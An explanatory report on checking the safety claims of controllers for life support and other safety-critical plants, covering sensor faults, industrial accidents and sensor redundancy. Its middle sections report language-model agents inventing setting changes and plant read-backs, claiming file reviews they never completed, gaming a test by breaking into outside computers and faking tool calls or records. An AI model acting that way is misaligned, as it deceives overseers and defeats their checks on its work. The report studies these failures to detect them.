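# Verifying safety claims made by autonomous controllers in safety-critical systems

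## The controller, its sensors and the claims to be checked

An automated controller is a device or program that reads sensors and commands equipment to keep a physical process within limits. Examples include household thermostats and the controllers that dose chlorine in a town's water, ventilate hospitals and tunnels, deliver insulin to patients or clean the air of a spacecraft. Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure could injure or kill people. The people who depend on such a system can rarely observe the conditions it controls; they cannot smell carbon dioxide, for example. They rely on displays, logs and messages, and most of this information comes from the controller itself.

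Verification here means finding out whether the controller's safety claims are true, including the broader claim that it will continue to keep people safe. Engineers estimate the true condition of the process from several imperfect readings, prove theorems about a model of the controller, attach a separate monitor, run statistical tests, write out the safety argument so that others can challenge it, and audit the program from outside or inside. These methods check different kinds of claims, so the terms need to be defined carefully first.

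### The control loop

The *plant* is the physical process under control, which in a habitat means the air and the equipment that treats it. The *state* is the true condition of the plant at a given moment. A *sensor* turns part of the state into a number, with some error. The *controller* compares that number with a target and sends a command to an *actuator*, which is a valve, fan, pump or heater. The actuator changes the plant, the sensor registers the change, and the loop repeats. The *safe set* is the collection of states in which nobody is harmed, and engineers usually write it as limits on physical quantities.

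The controller responds only to sensor readings, not directly to the state they measure. If a carbon dioxide sensor sticks at a low value, the control loop keeps running smoothly and the log shows healthy readings while carbon dioxide builds up.

Controllers vary widely in how much they control. *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) begins with the thermostat, which only switches something on or off. The next level is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, standard in industry, which adds three corrections based on the current gap between reading and target, the gap accumulated over time and how fast the gap is changing. A supervisory controller adjusts the targets of several such controllers to suit the system as a whole. Full automation also takes over the management that human operators would otherwise do.

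### A cabin with four people

In a hypothetical spacecraft, four people live in a sealed cabin of 100 cubic metres, and each exhales 1 kg of carbon dioxide a day. A scrubber, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, is either on or off. The controller regulates the partial pressure of carbon dioxide, which is the part of the total air pressure that this gas contributes, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Ordinary air pressure at sea level is 760 mmHg.

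With the scrubber off, the rise follows from the ideal gas law. Four kilograms a day is 167 grams an hour, and since a mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 grams, the crew add 3.79 moles an hour. At 22 °C, or 295 kelvin:

Rise per hour = nRT/V = (3.79 × 8.314 × 295) / 100 ≈ 93 pascals ≈ 0.7 mmHg

The scrubber removes 1.5 mmHg an hour, so with it running the level falls by 0.8 mmHg an hour. Writing p for the partial pressure and u for the scrubber (1 for on, 0 for off), the whole plant is one line:

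dp/dt = 0.7 − 1.5u

The limit is 4 mmHg at any moment, and the sensor's error never exceeds 0.3 mmHg. Suppose the controller starts the scrubber when the reading rises to 3 mmHg and stops it when the reading falls to 2 mmHg. If the scrubber fails to start, the true level may already be 3.3 mmHg, which leaves the crew one hour before it reaches 4 mmHg.

Flight engineers do the same calculation. *International Space Station (ISS) Carbon Dioxide (CO2) Partial Pressure Analysis* (2002) describes a spreadsheet that balances the CO2 the crew breathe out against what the station's American and Russian scrubbers remove, and it is simple enough to use in near real time in the mission's engineering support room. The invented values are fairly close to real ones, which this report takes from a technical brief, NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023), and from the revision of the spaceflight human-system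 standard that NASA (2026) approved in July.

| Quantity | Example | NASA's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide per person per day | 1 kg | 1.04 kg with exercise, 0.91 kg without |
| Limit | 4 mmHg at any moment | 3 mmHg as a one-hour average |
| Scrubber capacity | 1.5 mmHg an hour, about 8.6 kg a day | Six people's output for the station's main US unit with both beds running |

A cabin that stayed at 3.5 mmHg all day would meet the limit in the example but breach the standard, while a short spike to 4.5 mmHg might breach the example's limit and still meet the standard. The standard leaves the emergency limit to each programme, because the tolerable level depends on how long the exposure lasts, what the crew have to do and what medical care they can reach.

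Harm does not begin suddenly at either number. In its brief, NASA bases the 3 mmHg figure largely on headaches, which 19 of 49 astronauts on station expeditions reported. It estimates that keeping the risk under 1% would require a weekly average below 2.5 mmHg. Earlier requirements accepted between 3.8 and 7.5 mmHg. *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025) gives a typical range of 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg on the station. NASA has deleted carbon dioxide from its table of maximum allowable concentrations, reasoning that the gas does not fit that scheme, and manages it by the expected loss of health and performance. The boundary of a safe set therefore depends partly on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and even a perfect proof that a cabin stays under 4 mmHg shows that the cabin is safe only by that judgement.

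The example also simplifies the crew, because its figure of 0.7 is a daily average that hides the faster rise in carbon dioxide during exercise. By the brief's figures, a person exercising hard gives off about 0.3 kg of carbon dioxide an hour, roughly seven times as much as someone doing ordinary tasks. One person exercising while three others work would raise the level in this cabin by about 1.8 mmHg an hour, which is more than the scrubber can remove. With the scrubber running, half an hour of this would add only about 0.15 mmHg, but half an hour of all four exercising together would add about 1.7 mmHg.

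### Three kinds of claim

A *self-report* is a statement by the controller about the plant, its own actions or its own reliability. Examples include claims about the plant ("Carbon dioxide is below the limit"), the controller's actions ("I started the scrubber") and the future ("The limit will not be crossed"). These claims need different evidence, though a display may show all three with a single green light.

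**Claims about the plant** need a measurement of known accuracy, taken in the right place. In the example, a reading of 3.7 mmHg or less shows that the air at the sensor is within the limit, and a reading above 4.3 shows that it is not. A reading between those values shows neither. Taking more readings doesn't help much by itself. The standard suggests sampling carbon dioxide every five seconds, but the level in this cabin changes by about a thousandth of a mmHg in that time, far less than the sensor's error.

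A sensor's location matters as much as its accuracy, because a claim such as "carbon dioxide is below the limit" is about everywhere that people breathe, and a single sensor measures only one spot. In May 1999 a crew working inside the half-built International Space Station had symptoms that they attributed to bad air. The only carbon dioxide measurement on board came from a fixed monitor in one module. NASA responded by ordering a portable monitor, according to *Evaluation of a Portable Carbon Dioxide Monitor for Use Aboard the International Space Station* (2000). Without gravity, warm exhaled air does not rise away from the face, so a pocket of carbon dioxide can collect around a person without the wall sensor detecting it. NASA's *6.0 Natural and Induced Environments* (2025), a web edition of the standard's chapter on air and water, therefore requires enough ventilation to prevent pockets.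 It also requires a continuous record for each compartment that a hatch can isolate, a live display and an alarm.

**Claims about conduct** need a record of the action written by something other than the controller. "I started the scrubber" might mean that the program issued a command, that the fan began to turn, or that carbon dioxide began to leave the air, and each can be true without the next. The command log supports only the first. A separate meter on the fan's power supply supports the second. The third needs a measurement of the air, ideally at the scrubber's inlet and outlet, because a scrubber can run without removing carbon dioxide. UC Davis' *HOME*, a description of test rigs at a NASA-funded research institute, notes that moisture from a leak can ruin a scrubber's absorbent material unnoticed while a habitat is empty.

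The crew could check whether the scrubber works by watching the level, which in the example falls by 0.8 mmHg an hour if it works and rises by 0.7 if it does not. If the sensor's error is a steady offset, subtracting one reading from another cancels it, and the trend shows quickly. But the stated bound also allows the error to swing from one extreme to the other between readings, and in that worst case the crew need two readings 48 minutes apart to be certain. That leaves only 12 minutes of their hour to find and fit a replacement, which is a good reason to put a cheap independent meter on the fan.

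**Claims about the future** require a model of the plant, a list of assumptions, and grounds for believing both, because no present measurement can establish them. If the sensor reads 3 mmHg with the scrubber off, the claim that the level will stay within 4 mmHg for the next hour follows by arithmetic (3.3 + 0.7 = 4.0), provided that the sensor's error bound holds and nobody exercises. The claim that the level will *never* exceed 4 mmHg covers every state the cabin might reach and every response the controller might make, including its response to a broken scrubber, so no run of good readings, however long, can prove it. A controller's statements about its own reliability ("this system fails less than once in a thousand years") are also claims about the future, since they predict behaviour nobody has yet seen.

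### Controllers in use

Most safety-critical controllers run fixed control logic, meaning rules and equations that engineers wrote and other engineers can read. The individual life-support machines on the space station work this way, each with its own small controller. Jones recounts that NASA at first expected the station's life support to have supervisory control and automation, but found this infeasible during design work in the early 1990s. Later, when the equipment was in orbit and having problems, NASA turned to making the separate machines more reliable. In 2006 it dropped a requirement for automatic fault detection and recovery in the water system because this was too hard to implement.

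A test on the ground was more successful. *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats* (Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues, 1998) describes how four people lived in a closed habitat for 91 days while three layers of software ran the air recycling. The lowest layer did conventional control, the next sequenced tasks as conditions changed, and the top layer planned ahead. The software handled normal operation and the faults its designers had foreseen, and the crew stepped in only for novel ones. This is a respectable result, but the division of labour leaves people to handle exactly the cases in which nobody has checked the software's behaviour beforehand.

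Mission managers remained wary of autonomous control. The Remote Agent, a planning and control program on the Deep Space One probe, was meant to run the spacecraft for its whole mission. Freed notes in *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems* that it ended up with partial control for two non-critical weeks, and that even this was exceptional.

In *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Aaseng, Frank and colleagues describe a later NASA demonstration on a habitat with no crew aboard. They ran eight scenarios, some with faults, built around a 55-minute passage through shadow, when the habitat runs on batteries. Three flight computers ran identical software, and the system compared their commands to catch corrupted data. Every five minutes a power controller forecast the energy available over the next two hours, and a separate vehicle manager scheduled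 the equipment to fit that claim, with no person in between. Every application did its job. The air-side life support was simulated, so the test provides evidence about the software's behavior but little about whether real air would have stayed breathable.

Closed-loop controllers are already in daily use in medicine. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump for type 1 diabetes that adjusts the background dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. Successors from several makers followed. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose by some minutes, so the reading can differ from the current blood glucose even when the sensor is working properly.

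*Learned controllers* replace some or all of the written rules with a function that a computer fits to data, typically a neural network with too many numerical weights for anyone to read as rules. The best-known industrial example is the cooling of Google's data centres. According to Google DeepMind's 2018 account, neural networks took in readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose among the settings that met the operators' safety constraints. A conventional control system then checked each command against those constraints before carrying it out, and the operators could take back control at any time. The company reported energy savings of about 30%. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes a related system that saved about 9% and 13% of energy at two other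 commercial sites. The case for safety rested mainly on the conventional control layer, which engineers could read.

*Language-model agents*, the newest type of controller, are programs built around a model that takes in and produces text, and they act by calling software tools. The preprint *ARIA* proposes one for a Mars habitat, where a message to Earth takes between 4 and 24 minutes each way. Conventional fault detection feeds a set of specialised agents, and a language model turns their findings into ranked options for the crew. The model's output cannot operate the hardware, and a person has to confirm every intervention. This fits the caution that several governments' cyber-security agencies urged in their 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control. In the paper's case study, a scrubber degrades while an algae tank fails. With the system's advice, carbon dioxide peaks at 6.4 mmHg, below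 the paper's 7.6 mmHg threshold for cognitive impairment.

The case study is hypothetical, and both the rescue and the disaster it is compared with were invented for the paper. The peak is also more than twice NASA's one-hour limit for normal operation. The human check is weaker than it looks because the crew who must judge whether the suggested intervention is sound are, by the paper's premise, tired, short of time and probably unable to find the right one unaided. They would be judging it from fluent prose. A thermostat reports its state with a light that is on or off, whereas a language-model agent can explain at length what it did and why, and such agents sometimes describe actions they never took.

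## How readings and self-reports come to be false

An agent that describes an action it never took and a thermostat with a broken thermometer both produce false reports, but they need different repairs. Before a message such as "air normal" reaches the crew, a sensor measures the gas, a cable carries the signal, the controller estimates the state of the air, and a display shows the result. An error can enter at any of these steps, and the crew see only the display.

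| Term | What has gone wrong | In the cabin |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The instrument has stopped responding properly to what it measures | The reading sticks at 2.3 mmHg |
| Miscalibration | The instrument responds, but its numbers are off by a fixed amount or proportion | The sensor reads 1.2 mmHg too low |
| Falsified data | Somebody has altered or replaced a reading | An intruder replays yesterday's readings |
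| Command mistaken for effect | The record treats an order as though it were the result | The display shows "scrubber on", but the fan never turned |
| Mistaken belief | The controller draws a wrong conclusion from its information | It assumes that a worn-out scrubber still works |
| Omission | The report leaves out something its reader needs | "2.8 mmHg", with no mention that the sensor failed its last check |
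| Overclaiming | The report asserts an action or a finished job that the controller's own records contradict | "All sensor records reviewed", after opening half of them |
| Deception | The controller issues a false report in order to make people believe it | It reports 2.3 mmHg to stop the crew from switching it off |

"Belief" here means only the value or conclusion a program uses. More than one entry can apply to the same case, since a stuck sensor also gives the controller a mistaken belief. When classifying a real case, it helps to identify the first step in the chain where the information became false.

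A stuck sensor is much easier to spot in a log than an offset. When everything works, the level in the example cabin climbs from 2 to 3 mmHg in about 86 minutes with the scrubber off, then falls back in 75 minutes with it on. A stuck sensor shows a flat line instead, which is hard to believe after two hours with four people breathing in the cabin. If the sensor instead reads 1.2 mmHg low, four times its stated error, the log shows the usual swing between 2 and 3 mmHg while the true level swings between 3.2 and 4.2. The slopes and timing are still exactly right, so only a second instrument or a gas sample of known concentration can reveal the offset.

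A proportional error changes the slope of the readings. A sensor that showed 70% of the true value would register a rise of 0.49 mmHg an hour instead of 0.7, but a sleeping crew might produce much the same curve.

A plausible log is weak evidence against tampering, because an attacker can record readings from normal operation and replay them in place of the real ones. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while the operators' displays showed normal operation.

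### Three accidents

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, and the explosion and fires that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) later worked out the true liquid level. The displayed level had drifted down while the tower filled. At 11:16 a.m. the display showed 8.65 feet when the true level was 67 feet. At 12:42 p.m. it showed 8 feet when the true level was 140 feet, and at 1:04 p.m., sixteen minutes before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet when the true level was 158 feet.

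The level instrument covered only about five feet near the bottom of the tower, so it could not have shown the true level even if it had worked perfectly. It was also miscalibrated. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the setting came from data sheets that probably nobody had updated since 1975. The operator at the control board believed the reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up.

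A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and he took this as confirmation. The operators did not know at what level it should sound. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later put that level at about 8 feet, so the alarm had already failed during the night, when the previous shift filled the tower to the top of the instrument's range. A sight glass for viewing the liquid directly had been too dirty to use for years.

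The control system had evidence against the level reading. About 20,000 barrels a day were flowing into the tower, and a meter on the outlet showed 4,100 barrels a day flowing out. The outlet reading was also false, since the operator had shut the valve and knew it. Even so, the two figures together implied that the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour. The inflow and outflow appeared on separate screens, and the system did not calculate the difference.

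The false number at Texas City came from an instrument, but in the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a command to close a valve was mistaken for evidence that the valve had closed. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened when the pressure rose, as it should, but failed to close when the pressure fell, so coolant escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The plant had added the light as a safety improvement after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

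Other instruments at Three Mile Island did respond to the leak. The news site BTW Media lists a hot drain pipe, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure, and says operators took about two hours and 22 minutes to close another valve downstream. Some investigators blamed the operators, who had cut back the emergency cooling. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have stayed minor if they had left it running, but did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. The same reasoning seems to apply to automatic controllers, because a program that acts correctly on a false input will look from outside as if it has made a mistake.

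The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too steep. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Java, killing all 189 people aboard. The left sensor measuring this angle was reading about 21 degrees too high. The flight recorder shows that the left and right sensors disagreed from take-off to the end of the flight, but MCAS relied on only one. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes this reliance on a single sensor as one of nine contributing factors in the Indonesian investigators' final report. The pilots had no display of the angle, and the message warning of a sensor disagreement was not available on their aircraft. A similar accident followed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

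Comparing several sensors is the obvious remedy, though it has its own difficulties. It would not have corrected the false and missing statements people made before the crash. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had the same fault, stopped MCAS by cutting off the electric trim, and landed safely. They reported some malfunctions but did not mention cutting off the trim or the stall warning that had run throughout the flight. Nothing suggests they meant to mislead anyone, but the next crew took off without knowing what had happened.

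The engineer who fitted the left sensor described its installation test as satisfactory. The procedures required a record of the test values, but there was none, and the photographs offered as evidence showed a different aircraft. The investigators could not establish whether the test had succeeded. A claim about conduct usually cannot be verified when its only support comes from the person who made it.

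### Language-model agents at a working plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave language-model agents control of a real air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant, which several research groups use daily, dries air for a test chamber with commercial equipment of the kind found in industrial dry rooms. The study was mainly about how to supply an agent with knowledge of a particular plant, and the false reports were an incidental finding.

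The agents could act by one path only. A layer of ordinary software checked every command in a fixed order. It tested whether the run allowed changes to that setting, whether the value lay in the permitted range, whether a person had recently intervened, and whether the size and pace of the change were acceptable. Then it wrote the value to the plant, read it back and logged the command. It logged the refusals as well. (Limits like these are a simple form of monitoring.)

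In each run, the agent could change only one setting. It knew its goal but had to learn from refused changes which setting that was and how far it could move it. In eight runs, the goal was to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, the goal was to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C. Every ten minutes, the test program prompted the agent to continue.

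The agents reached the target band in 12 of 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs succeeded in about an hour. The two failed runs began with the chamber unusually warm after other people's experiments. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours, and the other ended after only 41 minutes, so neither shows whether the agent could have reached the band. The checking layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setting that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step.

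In at least four runs, agents reported setting changes that had not happened. In one temperature run, apparently one of the two failures, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. Twice the agent checked the setting, found it unchanged, and attributed the discrepancy to the plant.

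An invented read-back is particularly troublesome because a read-back is what a careful supervisor would ask to see. The checking layer's log immediately showed whether the read-back was real, which a good outcome would not have shown. At least four runs contained false reports and only two missed the band, so at least two agents completed the task but misdescribed how they did it.

Joo and Kim also counted the factual claims in each message that had no support in the prompt or the tool results of that turn. For GLM-5.2, a large model with freely available weights, 24% to 68% of claims per run were unsupported. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the plant's readings in every turn, the range was 4% to 19%. An unsupported claim can still be true, since a correct figure remembered from ten minutes earlier would count as unsupported. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two judges that scored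 the claims, but the two judges' scores for whole runs were very close. In two GLM-5.2 runs, the test program put the current readings into every prompt and asked again when the agent answered without using a tool. In those runs, 31% to 38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47% to 59% in comparable runs. The runs differed in length, so this is at most weak evidence of an improvement.

All this evidence comes from 14 runs at one plant. It shows that an agent can control real equipment adequately while giving a false account of it, but the rates may not hold elsewhere.

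### Claims of finished work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test on a different kind of work. Twelve models were asked to review collections of files and report how they had done it. The benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, including a security audit and checking a set of mathematical proofs. A complete record of each run showed what the model had seen. The standard was lenient, since a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. All the files together would have fitted into the model's context window.

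In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. The final report on such a run could admit the gap, omit it, or explicitly claim a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two misleading. Of the incomplete runs, 80.4% had misleading reports, with 52.8% claiming a complete review and 27.5% omitting the gap.

The ranking of models can reverse when omissions are counted along with outright false claims. xAI's Grok-4.6 made false claims in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, against 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Grok-4.6 failed to mention the gap in another 65.9%, which Claude Opus 5 never did, so the combined rates are about 76% and 59%. A crew would have reason to care about the combined rate, because a report that doesn't mention an unread file leaves much the same impression as one that falsely states that the file was read.

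The tasks also contained planted defects. Agents that claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, so their reviews were no better for the admission, but readers at least knew to check the work again.

These figures transfer only partly to plant control. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require long, thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against generalizing the rates to all agent work. An agent that skips a file meets no consequence later in the task, but if a scrubber never starts, carbon dioxide keeps rising and every later reading contradicts the claim that it is running. The Korean run shows that an agent can still explain such a contradiction away. Most plant controllers also run fixed logic and produce no free-form account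 of their work in which they could overclaim.

The benchmark's file-review task most closely matches the paperwork around a plant. Before certifying that a system is fit to run, somebody has to review its calibration certificates, alarm histories and maintenance logs. An agent asked to confirm that all 200 of a habitat's sensor records are in date faces much the same task.

### Why a false report need not show intent

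OverclaimBench defines overclaiming as making a statement that conflicts with evidence in the agent's own context. This definition is usable because people can check for the conflict in a log, but it doesn't establish whether the agent "knew" better in any sense.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose a stricter test. They define an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgement at the moment it reports, in a setting that requires faithful reporting. For a statement p, such as "the fan is running", write J(p) for whether the system judges p to be true and R(p) for whether its report affirms p. Where faithful reporting is required, there is an honesty bug if

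J(p) ≠ R(p) for at least one p.

The formula does not include the fan's true state, so a controller that wrongly estimates that the fan is running, and reports that estimate, passes the test. A controller fails if it estimates that the fan is stopped but reports it running, even if the fan is in fact running. The definition excludes omissions because they assert nothing, so a controller could pass while withholding a great deal of information.

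J(p) is hard to determine. The best evidence that Xiao and colleagues allow is the model's original reasoning text, which some models write before they answer. If the log shows that a fan has stopped, and the model writes this in its reasoning but then reports that the fan is running, the case for an honesty bug is good. If only the log and the report survive, the report is still false, but the verdict on honesty is "inconclusive". The reasoning text can also mislead, as in a case they cite where a model tried to upload material to an outside address although its reasoning had described replying without any tools. The paper is a proposal without experiments, and nobody yet knows how often its test would give a conclusive verdict.

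A false claim is deceptive only if the system made it in order to be believed. There is usually a much simpler explanation. The software around a model may drop a reading from the summary it passes on, so that the model reaches a mistaken conclusion and reports it faithfully. A model trained on many reports of successful operations may also state a read-back value it never obtained, because such reports normally contain one.

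Training can favour false reassurance even if the model never decides to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders who see only a convincing summary will rate an admission of partial work below a claim of complete work. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI traced an earlier model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

Some agents do seem to falsify records deliberately. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers while trying to game a test. Some of them expected the scorer to inspect their records and experimented with tampering. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation group METR that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Faking a record because someone will read it is hard to explain as a mistake. A log is therefore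 useful for checking a controller's claims only if the controller cannot write to it.

### Four controllers that report "air normal"

Suppose the carbon dioxide in four identical cabins has reached 4.2 mmHg, above the limit of 4, and all four controllers report "air normal".

In the first cabin, the sensor stuck at 2.3 mmHg while the scrubber was off. The controller never received a reading of 3 mmHg, so it never started the scrubber, and after 2 hours and 43 minutes the true level had reached 4.2 mmHg.

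In the second case, the controller started the scrubber when the level was 3 mmHg, but the absorbent was spent and removed nothing. The controller's model assumed that the scrubber was working, so after 103 minutes it estimated the level at 2.3 mmHg. The controller therefore rejected the sensor's correct reading of 4.2 mmHg as a fault.

In the third case, the controller ordered the scrubber on at 3 mmHg, but the fan never turned. The program bases its "normal" message on the order and does not check the fan or the air.

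The fourth controller is a language-model agent whose training rewarded reassuring reports. The sensor is sending it 4.2, and it has not started the scrubber.

A portable meter reads 4.2 in every cabin, which proves all four reports false. The crew can fetch the spare scrubber on that evidence alone, but they cannot tell from it what to repair.

| Cause | Sensor's own log | Scrubber command and fan power | What would correct the report |
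|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor | Flat at 2.3 | No command, no power | A new sensor |
| Wrong model | Rises to 4.2 | Command given, fan drew power | A model that allows for a worn scrubber |
| Unchecked command | Rises to 4.2 | Command given, no power | A status message based on the fan or the air |
| Trained reassurance | Rises to 4.2 | No command, no power | Retraining, or a display that bypasses the agent |

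The sensor's log and a power meter on the fan are enough to distinguish the four cases, as long as the controller can't alter either record. But those two records can't establish the cause in the last row by themselves. They show only that the correct reading reached the agent's input and that no command followed. Investigators should next find out whether the reading reached the model itself or was lost in the software around it. If it was lost, the agent was simply mistaken, and the software needs repair.

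If the reading did reach the model, investigators can run the same situation many times on a simulator, with the air sometimes good and sometimes bad, and count the false alarms and false reassurances. A confused agent should make both kinds of error, whereas one with a trained habit of reassurance should err mostly towards "normal". Investigators can also compare the agent's actions with its reports. If it reliably starts the spare scrubber when the true reading is above 4 mmHg while still reporting 2.3, its behaviour depends on the true reading, and a misread sensor is no longer a plausible explanation. Determining whether the agent aims to deceive might also require looking for its beliefs in the model's internal workings.

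Real cases may be harder to classify, because one controller can have two of these faults at once. An agent that tends to give reassuring reports and also has a stuck sensor would produce the records in the table's first row. The crew would rightly replace the sensor, but the agent would still report "air normal" the next time the air went bad.

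## Establishing the true state when some sensors are wrong

In the four cabins, the crew could use a portable meter to determine the true level because they had reason to trust it. Often nobody knows beforehand which instrument is accurate. The crew must then work out the true level from how well the readings fit together and what they know about the cabin.

### Observability and redundancy

A plant is *observable* if its readings over some stretch of time, together with a correct model and the known commands, determine its state. The carbon dioxide sensor makes the cabin's level observable, and also the scrubber's performance, which no instrument measures directly. If the level falls by 0.8 mmHg an hour, the scrubber is removing 1.5 mmHg an hour, and if it falls by only 0.2, the scrubber is removing 0.9. A power meter on the fan doesn't make the level observable. It shows whether the level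 should be rising or falling, but the same power record fits a cabin that started at 2 mmHg and one that started at 6.

*Redundancy* means that the state stays observable after some instruments fail. The simplest way to get it is to install duplicate sensors. Another way is analytical redundancy, where engineers use a physical law to calculate a quantity from measurements of other quantities.

### How many sensors a vote needs

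Suppose several sensors measure the same level and up to m of them may be wrong. A trusted voter is a circuit, program or person that receives every reading and does not itself fail. It needs 2m + 1 sensors, so that at least m + 1 correct readings outnumber the m wrong ones. With only 2m sensors, m matching wrong readings would tie with the m correct ones. Tolerating one wrong sensor therefore takes three sensors, and tolerating two takes five.

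Working sensors rarely agree exactly, so a voter usually takes the median. With three sensors and one of them wrong, the median is either a correct reading or a value between two correct readings. In the cabin, the median must therefore be within 0.3 mmHg of the true value, however far off the wrong reading is.

If the three sensors read 2.3, 4.1 and 4.2, the median is 4.1. The first sensor must be wrong, and the other two together place the true level between 3.9 and 4.4. Voting has identified the faulty sensor but hasn't established whether the level is above the limit of 4, so the crew should act as if it is.

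Detecting an error takes fewer sensors than correcting it. If two sensors differ by more than 0.6 mmHg, at least one is outside its stated error, but the difference doesn't show which. Comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors on the Lion Air aircraft could have revealed such a disagreement, which would have been enough reason to stop MCAS from acting on either.

### Agreement without a trusted voter

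A single voter is a single point of failure, so designers often have several computers exchange readings and decide separately. The computers must still act alike, but a faulty one may send different values to different neighbours. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that coping with m such faulty computers takes at least 3m + 1 computers in all.

All non-faulty units must use the same value, and if the unit that sent the value is also non-faulty, they must use what it sent.

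Three units cannot establish the true state when one of them is faulty. For example, unit A might read the carbon dioxide sensor and send "high" or "normal" to units B and C, which then compare what they received.

- Suppose A is sound and sends "high" to both, but C is faulty and tells B that it received "normal". B has to use "high", because A is sound.
- Suppose instead that A is faulty and sends "high" to B and "normal" to C. C truthfully tells B that it received "normal". B now holds exactly the same messages as before, so it again uses "high". By the same reasoning C uses "normal", and two sound units disagree.

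No other rule would help B, because it receives the same messages in both situations. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one have seemed to prove false results in this field, and they cite a rigorous proof of this result.

Adding a fourth unit solves this problem. A sends its value to B, C and D, each of them relays what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it then holds. If D is faulty, B and C each hold two copies of A's true value, so the majority is correct whatever D sends. If A is faulty, B, C and D relay correctly, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result. Tolerating more faults takes more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly.

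The 3m + 1 rule applies when a faulty unit can misreport what another unit sent. If every unit signs its messages and nobody can forge a signature, three units can tolerate one fault, because signing both "high" and "normal" reveals that a unit is faulty.

Computers can agree on a wrong value. If A's sensor is stuck at 2.3 mmHg, four working computers will agree on 2.3. Computers wired to the same sensor may also disagree, because a failing sensor can send a marginal signal that some read as 0 and others as 1. An important quantity therefore needs several sensors, as well as computers that agree on what each sensor sent. Three computers that compare commands, like those in NASA's test on the uncrewed habitat, can outvote a faulty one among them only if the component that counts the votes is trustworthy.

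### Combining sensors of different kinds

A habitat is more likely to have one or two carbon dioxide sensors in each room than five side by side, along with instruments for pressure, flow and power. *Secure state estimation* is the theory of when such a mixture determines the state even though an attacker has chosen some of the readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, start from this model:

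x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, the matrix A describes how it changes from one moment to the next, and C gives what each sensor would read if it worked. The last term, e, is the error in the readings, which is zero for working sensors and can be anything for corrupted ones. Known commands, such as switching a scrubber on, add a known term and do not affect the result.

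Fawzi and colleagues proved that a method can recover the state with any q sensors corrupted if and only if, for any two different possible states, the correct readings of more than 2q sensors would differ at some point in the record. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) expresses this condition as a requirement that the plant stay observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

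The number is 2q rather than q because an attacker can create a tie. Suppose that two different states would look the same to every sensor except some group of 2q. The plant is in one of these states, and the attacker makes half of the group read as they would in the other. Then q sensors match only one state, q match only the other, and the remaining sensors match both. Either state would explain the readings if exactly q sensors were corrupted, so no computation on the readings can determine which state is the true one. When every sensor measures the same single quantity, the condition reduces to the voter's requirement of 2q + 1 sensors. In every case, recovering the true state requires that fewer than half the sensors be corrupted.

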